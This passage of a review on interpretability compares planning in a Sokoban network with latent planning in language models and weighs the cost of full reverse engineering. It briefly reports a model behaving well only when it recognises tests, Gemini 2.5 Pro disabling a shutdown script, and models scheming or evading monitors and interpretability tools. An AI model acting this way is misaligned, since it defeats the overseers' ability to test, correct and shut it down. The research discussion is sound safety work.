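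The question matters for safety because a language model might plan without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that such planning could let a model scheme, meaning pursue secret goals, without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Researchers have caught models scheming in experiments by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, but this method would miss a plan that the model never wrote down.

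### Where the analogy breaks

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in its text. These lists are not laid out like a board, so researchers cannot tell from a plan to fix a computer program, for example, which tokens should hold it. In most language models, information also passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model cannot go back and record a plan at tokens it has already read.

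The goals differ too. In Sokoban, a target is a red square and always means the same thing. A language model usually receives its goal in words, and that goal can be almost anything. A probe that finds the goal in the model's activations may only show that the model has read the prompt.

A language model can also write down a step of its plan and read it back, which leaves less to plan internally. Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban network revises its plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself. But DeepSeek-R1 corrects itself in its written reasoning, which people can read without a probe.

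A single channel in the Sokoban network often has a role we can identify, but a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated concepts. Inspecting neurons one by one, as the FAR.AI team did with channels, would therefore reveal little about a language model. Hanna and Ameisen instead use transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a block of neurons using a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one concept.

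The two kinds of network also face different pressure to plan during training. Most of a language model's early training consists of predicting the next word of existing text. Failing to prepare for a later word does little harm there, because the text supplies the correct words in between. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may face more pressure to plan, because they have to continue from their earlier choices. Throughout its training, the Sokoban network had to continue from its own moves.

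### Telling a plan from a prediction

Reading a future word from a model's activations does not show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future numbers, but the task requires no planning. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions another possibility, called "breadcrumbs", in which information the model computes for the current word also happens to be useful for later ones.

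Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If this representation causes the model to produce "Austin" after "is", the model is planning forward. This example doesn't show backward planning, because the model would have produced "is" whatever the capital was.

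*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires a feature to encode a future token and to influence whether the model produces it. These tests resemble the FAR.AI team's requirement that a plan be readable and causally effective. Backward planning also requires the goal to influence earlier steps, which always happens in Sokoban because a target's position affects the first push.

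### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The search for plans in language models began with games and puzzles. In 2024, for example, Men and colleagues studied whether models look ahead when rearranging blocks. Poetry later became the standard test, because a rhyme fixes the sound of a word well before the model writes it.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) credits the first study of planning in poetry to Lindsey and colleagues, who examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

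They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the example they tested token by token, the injection worked only at the line break. This suggests the plan has a specific location, much as a Sokoban path lies on particular squares.

This evidence meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because their method missed some features. The evidence also comes from a few examples in a closed model, as Maar and colleagues point out, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

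### Planning in larger and smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen tested simpler planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

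The larger models contained features for the planned word, and these features affected whether the models chose "a" or "an". Setting the features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it. The interventions had almost no effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the models' default. The planned-word features acted largely through other features that promote "a" or "an". When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker.

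The models did less planning when they wrote couplets. The 14-billion model rhymed about 60% of the time, and its circuit worked as follows:

1. It begins the second line with little planning.
2. As the line nears its end, features that detect this become active.
3. These features make the model look back to the end of the first line and copy the features for its rhyme.
4. The copied features promote a rhyming word.

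When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features with those for another sound, the larger models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the models had chosen the earlier words to lead to that rhyme, they removed the last word from each new line and had the model finish it, while still steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme no more often than when it finished the original line. They conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but do little backward planning.

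Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with two rhymes and added it at the end of the first line. This steering changed the rhyme in all the models. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, so that only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. The models restored the rhyme more often than chance, which is evidence of backward planning. In a separate task, steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed the article before the answer.

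The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues test whether the wording helps at all, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether it adds anything to a strong push towards the rhyme, and such a push could hide a small benefit. The preparation may also cover only a few words. In Gemma 2 9B, one model that Maar and colleagues studied closely, two attention heads account for most of the steering effect, and they contribute mainly towards the end of the line. A phrase such as "in the night" can set up a rhyme without a plan for the whole line.

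#### Where the edit has to work

Steering at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan than steering at the last word of the first line, because a line break has no sound to rhyme with. Changing the activations at the last word is almost the same as changing the word itself. If a model attends to that word only when it produces the rhyme, the edit will succeed even though the model stored no plan. Similarly, moving a target on a Sokoban board changes the route but does not show that the network had stored one.

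Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared these two places in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the best swap produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts the plausible range is 48% to 78%. The other models, including Llama with 70 billion parameters, continued to rely on the rhyming word, and the swap had almost no effect on them.

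Size alone therefore does not determine whether a model stores its rhyme at the line break. Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on what the model does.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma 3 to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyming word to the line break. Swapping any one of them had no measurable effect, but swapping all five produced the other rhyme in 46% of cases. The copied paths in the Sokoban network make ablations difficult in the same way.

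These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small, so their lack of long-range planning is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Models that repeat their layers

Some language models run the same layers several times before choosing each token, as DRC(3,3) does before each move in Sokoban. These looped models are the language models most similar to DRC(3,3), and one might expect their extra passes to work like thinking steps.

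Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, tracked eight looped models from pass to pass. In six models, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were already final after one pass. Harder mathematics problems barely changed how the loop behaved. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, was the exception. Only 33% of its choices were final after the first pass, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%. In arithmetic, its choices also changed more often between passes when the numbers had more digits.

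More passes can make a model worse. The base versions of Ouro, another looped model, were trained with four passes. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller one with six, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Training may have prepared Ouro for only a limited number of passes, much as the FAR.AI network stops benefiting after about six thinking steps.

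Other researchers have found little sign of step-by-step reasoning in the loop. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tracked the intermediate and final results of problems inside Huginn and found limited evidence that it works through them in order. Extra passes brought only marginal gains. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, report that in many looped models each layer approaches its own fixed state and returns to it on every pass. Each pass also goes through much the same stages of processing as an ordinary model. This looks more like repeating a complete calculation than extending a path by a few squares per tick, as the small network does.

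However, most of these measurements concern the next token. This is like watching only the next-action channels in Sokoban, which show the coming move and almost nothing of the plan behind it. A looped model could choose its next word on the first pass and use the remaining passes to prepare later words. To rule this out, researchers would have to check every pass for signs of those later words.

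The designs also differ in what they carry forward. DRC(3,3) keeps its plan from one move to the next. Huginn receives the prompt again on every pass through its loop, but it restarts the loop from random numbers for each token. It can still use its earlier computation through attention, but it has no single state that carries over between tokens, where it could keep a plan up to date.

### Four mechanisms without the grid

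The table restates four parts of the Sokoban algorithm as proposals for testing language models.

| Mechanism without the grid | Intervention | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stores a separate action for each situation it expects to reach | Change the stored action for one later situation | Only the action in that situation changes | All later actions change together |
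| The plan grows from the goal as well as from the start | Change the step nearest the goal before the middle of the plan exists | The step before it changes to match | The rest of the plan ignores the change |
| Competing options suppress one another | Strengthen one option | The others weaken inside the model | The others stay equally strong until the output |
| Near and distant steps have separate stores | Erase a step from the distant store, early or late | Only the early erasure removes the step | The same features hold the step throughout |

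**Actions attached to situations.** The Sokoban network attaches actions such as "push right" to individual squares. A language model moving through a building in a text game might similarly attach an exit to each room's name. The main alternative is that it stores an ordered list, such as "north, east, east". A researcher could tell the two apart by moving the player two rooms ahead along the planned route. A model that stored an exit for each room would take the correct one, while a model that followed a list would try the exit meant for an earlier room. The model would have to move at once, since either kind could recover by planning again. The rhyme experiments can't distinguish the two, because each concerns only one future word.

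**Suppression of rejected options.** Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" features resemble two Sokoban routes that are active at the same time, but suppressing "rabbit" could lead to "habit" simply because it was the next most likely word. A language model also has less need for a winner-takes-all mechanism, because its last step turns token scores into probabilities, so raising one token's score automatically lowers the probability of every other token. The informative test is therefore to strengthen "rabbit" at the line break and check whether the "habit" features weaken in the layers before the output. If they do, blocking the connection between the two sets of features should keep both words active, as both routes stayed active in the corresponding Sokoban ablation.

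**Separate stores.** The couplet circuit in Qwen-3 somewhat resembles the Sokoban network's long-term channels. The model stores the rhyme at the end of the first line and copies it into the second line when it is needed. Signs that the line is ending trigger the copying in Qwen-3, whereas the trigger in the Sokoban network is the completion of an earlier step. Over very short distances, there is also evidence against separate stores, because the features for words such as "accountant" seem to represent the word in any context, not only when the model is planning to say it.

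### A proposed experiment on growth from the goal

Backward planning in a couplet shows that a planned word can influence the words before it, but not that the model builds a chain of steps starting from the goal, as the Sokoban network does. The experiment proposed below would test for such a chain, but nobody is known to have run it.

The task is to find a route through rooms with arbitrary names. Each prompt lists which rooms connect, in shuffled order, and then names the start and the goal. The shortest route passes through five rooms, A, B, C, D and E. The model has to give the route immediately, without written working. The start and the goal should have equally many dead ends nearby, because a model may tend to search from whichever end has fewer. The tree-searching transformer did this when it climbed the tree from the goal.

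Huginn is a suitable model because it settles on its answers gradually. It would probably need extra training on such routes first. A positive result would then show that a language model can learn to plan from both ends, but it would not show that language models ordinarily do.

The experiment follows the order that Bush and colleagues used on the Cambridge network, which was to probe for the parts of a plan, watch them form and then change them:

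1. Train five probes to read the five rooms from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it writes any of the answer. Lu and colleagues found that what one can read from Huginn depends heavily on the layer, so each of the four layers in its loop needs its own probes.
2. Record when each room first becomes readable on new routes.
3. Build routes that fork after C, so that the model can reach the goal equally well through D and E or through X and Y. When the model is heading for D and E, wait until E is readable but D is not, and change E to Y.
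4. Check whether the model's answer now goes through X.

If the plan grows by one connection at a time, the rooms should become readable in one of these orders:

| Direction of growth | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| From the goal only | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| From both ends | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The order alone would not be enough, since a room may be readable without influencing the answer. Replacing E with Y tests for that influence. If the model uses E to choose D, the replacement should lead it to choose X instead. If it builds the route only from the start, it will still choose D, because D follows C, and then either restore E or give an impossible route from D to Y.

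Two controls are necessary. The first is a random change of the same size, which shows how often merely disturbing the model switches the route. The second uses routes with the fork at the other end, where changing A should change B. That result would confirm that the editing method works and that the plan also grows from the start.

The hypothesis fails for this model if D and E never become readable before C, or if changing E switches the route no more often than the random change does. If only A is readable before the answer begins, the model is probably working out the route as it writes. The result is inconclusive if all five rooms become readable at the same layer, which could easily happen because attention can link any two tokens and a few layers can join several pieces of a route. The experiment would then need longer routes to spread the process over more layers.

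### Finding a model's goal

Taufeeque and colleagues hope researchers will be able to find a network's true goal inside it, but they say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal. If these agents do, they must have some way of ranking possible plans. Researchers who found that ranking mechanism could, in principle, check which plans it ranks highest before the agent acts on them.

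Nobody has yet separated the Sokoban network's goal from the weights that find routes, so an auditor who looked for a stored goal in such a system might find only a collection of tendencies.

Language models may not have a single planner to audit, either. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 learns to plan task by task, starting with cases that are common and important for its training. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for rhymes contribute little when the same model answers questions. Auditing one planning circuit might therefore reveal nothing about another.

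A harmful goal may also never appear as a word in the output. Features for "rabbit" are relatively easy to find because the model eventually outputs "rabbit", and researchers can start from that word. For a hidden goal, Hanna and Ameisen suggest working back from a whole action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find a pattern of activity that represents that action and affects it, and few have tried.

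Even if a probe could read a goal clearly, the auditor would still have to change the goal inside the model and see whether its behaviour followed. Most of Ma and Rui's models failed this test. Failing to find a goal would be just as hard to interpret, because the goal could be in features that the transcoder missed.

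## Whether complete reverse engineering is worth its cost

FAR.AI published its first paper on the Sokoban network in July 2024 and presented the weight-level account at ICLR about two years later, in 2026. In between, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand, and they still call the result partial. A research group choosing its next project could finish reverse engineering this network, attempt a larger one in the same way, or use cruder tools on commercial language models. The choice depends on how fast the labour grows with network size, and on what a nearly complete explanation makes possible that cruder methods do not.

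### How the labour grows

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, about 96 times as many as the Sokoban network. If the work grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same team would need nearly two centuries to explain GPT-2 small equally well.

Parameter count is a poor measure of the work involved, though. Nearly two thirds of the Sokoban network's parameters are in the output block, which needed little explanation once the team had found the channels that carry the next move to it. A kernel performs the same computation on every square, so one explanation covers the whole board. The mechanisms also recur in all four directions, and an automatic rule found path channels in four more networks.

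Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, hopes for similar savings in language models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) suggests that researchers who rigorously understand small models may find recurring motifs in them. He writes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about creating an interpretable GPT-2.

Other features of larger networks could make the work grow faster than the networks do. Each kernel links a pair of channels, so doubling the channels in every layer of the Sokoban network would quadruple the kernels between them, from 24,576 to 98,304. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its feed-forward layers, 384 for every channel in the Sokoban network, and a typical neuron does not have one clear role. This is usually called superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have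 to share neurons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this among the reasons that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach.

The essay also lists self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher removes one, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the removed component did. The Sokoban network has a mild version of this problem, because several layers hold copies of the same plan. Language models that act as agents are harder still to explain, because their behaviour depends on text they have sampled and tools they have called over many turns. An explanation of one pass through the weights therefore covers only part of the algorithm.

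### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to fully understand much smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

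ARC requires an explanation to produce a numerical estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from its weights. The estimate should be at least as close to the true accuracy as one obtained by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. It chooses between two answers using a weighted difference of the inputs, with different weights in each of six regions of the input space. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate as accurately.

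To judge full understanding, ARC also counts how much luck the explanation relies on. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them adds 14 bits of "surprise", comparing the weights in the four safe regions adds 4, and the two near-equalities add about 22. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than what training needed to select this network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

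Checking regions one by one works only for shallow networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | How much ARC understands | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | All of it | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less all of it | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | The approximate roles of 5 of 16 hidden neurons | 99%, using 22 hidden neurons |

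In the 432-parameter network, one neuron tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds it. Three more neurons extend this scheme. ARC used a generalised version to build a network by hand that is more accurate than the trained one. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built network, so knowing a good method for the task was not enough to explain how the trained network does it.

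*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. It adds that biologists seem undaunted by their own task. ARC's 432-parameter network is also closed and deterministic, yet it is not easy to explain, so these properties are not enough to make a network easy to explain.

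The Sokoban network is about 3,000 times larger than the one ARC failed to fully explain. The FAR.AI team could explain so much of it because they accepted a looser standard. To meet ARC's standard, they would have to derive the network's 76.6% solve rate on medium levels from its weights. Playing 1,000 random levels gives that figure with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the derivation would have to be at least as accurate with no more computation. The FAR.AI account does not provide such an estimate.

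"Complete" can therefore refer to two very different standards of explanation. In about two years, a small team can explain a million-parameter network well enough to guide experiments and repairs. Meeting ARC's standard is beyond current methods even for a network with a few hundred parameters. ARC concludes that researchers should first make such small networks easy to explain, and says the field has put too little effort into them compared with partial explanations of very large models. It ultimately wants an algorithm that produces the estimates, which would remove most of the human labour but might not give people an explanation they could read.

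### What a detailed account can offer

Gao compares detailed understanding to a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but this takes many experiments and can mislead, while a debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He thinks detailed understanding matters most when a model's behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not it is scheming.

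In the Sokoban research, the FAR.AI team read individual channels and found two rival routes for one box, which the 2024 probes had missed. More behavioural tests might never have shown whether these routes existed.

Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if its developers know why it works. A commenter on his essay adds that developers who use an interpretability tool to correct a model also give the model an incentive to evade the tool. The commenter thinks a deeper explanation may be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of a problem. Both arguments are plausible, but they concern future models and have little direct evidence.

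Repairs are more tangible. For example, the team scaled up the Sokoban network's recurrent kernels, which let it solve a 40×40 level. But someone who knew nothing about path channels might have found the same repair by trying a few multipliers, or might have retrained the network on larger boards instead. The team compared the repair with scaling other sets of weights but not with retraining, so the repair supports the explanation but does not show that finding the explanation was the easiest way to fix the network.

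The better practical argument for studying this network so closely is that researchers can use it to check interpretability tools against known answers. The channel labels showed that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. Researchers cannot make this check on a language model, because nobody knows which activations the model really uses. The check is useful even if language models plan in an entirely different way, since a tool that gives wrong answers on a small, well-understood network deserves less trust on a large one.

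### What cruder tools already achieve

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping these would lead to an interpretable representation of any activation. In their 2025 essay, the team say they had been measuring the wrong thing. They made the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but could not say what the greater accuracy would let anyone do. They learned more from trying practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false.

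The team now prefer to start with a task that gives clear feedback and to try the simplest methods first. Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers calculated a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

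In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers did not need the model's activations to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They read its chain of thought, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

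Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has first-hand experience of the ambitious approach, having earlier helped reverse-engineer the modular-addition network. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk published by FAR.AI, he argued for prioritizing critical problems for safe AI over complete understanding of a model. Google DeepMind likewise wrote in a companion post that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

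This reasoning counts against more work on the Sokoban network in particular. Google DeepMind holds studies of toy models, and even of GPT-2 small, to a higher standard, because such studies may uncover quirks absent from the most capable models. By that standard, another year spent on the 21 unlabelled channels would need a clear purpose beyond labelling them all.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further and doubt that the goal makes sense for large models. They compare AI systems to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking every molecule. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller.

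Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to how much work earlier attempts took. DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to perform it. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the behaviour less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to change a model's behaviour without tracing its circuits.

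The comparison with memory is less convincing than the one with the weather. An engineer can look up the part of an aircraft that matters without keeping the whole aircraft in mind. Similarly, someone using the Sokoban account to find out why a path stopped at a wall can ignore the channels that choose the next move.

Their argument about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation describes what a network usually does, but the dangerous behaviour may be in the exceptions it leaves out. Suppose the Sokoban network had a harmful habit that appeared on one level in 10,000. A test on 512 levels, the number the team used to study backtracking, would have only a 5% chance of including such a level. The habit would barely affect the solve rate, and the weights behind it could easily be in the channels nobody has labelled.

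Another commenter on Gao's essay similarly objects that, to be certain of any answer about a network, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. That requires accounting for all the detail the explanation was meant to spare people. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee from a partial account. The objection is not a reason to prefer probes or steering, because they can miss a rare behaviour just as easily.

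### Ways to reduce the labour

The cost would fall if researchers could begin with better units than channels or neurons. Parameter decomposition tries to find such units in the weights of a finished network. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n$$

and adjusts the components until each is simple and only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Ideally, each component then corresponds to one mechanism, even if that mechanism is spread over several layers or shares its neurons with others.

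In the Sokoban network, one component might contain the weights that extend rightward paths in all three layers, and another the weights through which "down" suppresses "right". Grouping the weights this way would be useful because each mechanism is spread over many kernels, most of which have a shifted or slightly enlarged version of the ideal pattern. Gao calls two versions of the method, APD and SPD, a promising alternative, but gives no results for them. The Sokoban network would make a good test because people have already separated path extension from suppression by eye, so a decomposition that mixed the two would have failed. People or AI systems would still have to work out what each component does.

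A different approach is to train a network that is easier to understand. Gao's group forces most of a language model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has few connections. He compares the result with a well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. That circuit has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the feed-forward layers. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

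Gao's group also used a somewhat stricter test than the 2022 researchers. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, rather than over examples of the task alone, and the circuit still performed the task. This is good evidence that sparse training produces simpler circuits for selected behaviours. The work does not yet explain a whole model, because neurons chosen at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in these circuits.

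The comparison also involves different networks, because sparse training creates a new model that may not solve a task in the same way as the model people use. Gao thinks researchers could extend the method to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model's activations to those of an ordinary one on a narrow set of inputs. He accepts that sparse training itself cannot scale to the largest models. Google DeepMind's team wrote in December 2025 that they saw no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming cheap enough to build at that scale.

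AI agents could reduce the human effort required without changing the network. An agent could view a channel on many levels, propose a label for it, and predict its activity on new levels. It could then edit the channel to test the prediction, and revise the label if the test failed. Google DeepMind says the field's successes already include investigations systematic enough for agents to carry out. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues ask whether the Sokoban network could be a test case for automating interpretability.

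The team itself has automated one step, with a rule that finds path channels. But people first had to discover what a path channel was and write the rule. An agent given only the weights and the game would have to discover that concept itself, which is the more laborious part of the work.

The published labels are also a flawed standard for grading an agent, because the paper may have been in the agent's training data and some of the labels are doubtful. A fairer test would use a network trained from a new random seed and judge the agent's labels by interventions on that network. If edits based on its labels for box-movement channels worked about as often as the team's did in the original network (86.3%), the agent would have matched the team on this part of the task, even if it named the channels differently.

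### Results that should change the allocation

The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask everyone to stop. Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his draft, along with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban network. The camps disagree mainly about what the next researcher to join the field should do, which matters because the field is small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach.

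On present evidence, completely explaining a leading language model is not realistic. Detailed work on a few small networks is easier to justify if researchers use them to test tools. For the Sokoban network, that would mean trying decomposition methods and AI agents before labelling the remaining channels by hand.

Google DeepMind wants evidence that reverse engineering helps with practical tasks, and a contest on the Sokoban network could test this. Researchers would retrain several copies of the network to give each a hidden behavior, such as leaving the last box off its target whenever the walls formed a certain shape. Two teams would then spend the same number of hours looking for these behaviors. Both would have recorded games, probes and steering, but only the second would have the weight-level account. If the second team found clearly more of the behaviors, pragmatists would have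 a reason to fund more such accounts. If it had no advantage even on a network this small and well mapped, the case for spending years on larger ones would be much weaker.

Answering Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would require correct predictions about rare cases. Researchers would have to identify from the weights a type of level that the network should fail, before anyone had seen it fail, and then confirm the prediction on many such levels. The explanation of the zig-zag failures came after the failures had been observed.

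The decisive result for ARC would be a method that estimates the accuracy of its 432-parameter network from the weights as efficiently as random testing does. ARC says it would consider this a major research breakthrough. If capable AI agents worked for a long time and failed to find such a method, that would be a strong reason to stop treating full understanding of language models as a goal.

Gao does not say what would change his mind, though he concedes that full understanding might not be possible. He reports that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available measures. Continued zero scores as sparse models grew towards the size of GPT-1 would suggest that the simple circuits found so far are exceptions. Rising scores would support his plan of moving to larger models one at a time.

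Automation could reduce the labour required faster than anything else. If an agent could produce an account like the Sokoban one for a new network in a few days, reverse engineering would no longer take two years of human labour, and whether it is worth doing would depend almost entirely on whether the finished account helps anyone catch a problem that simpler tools miss.
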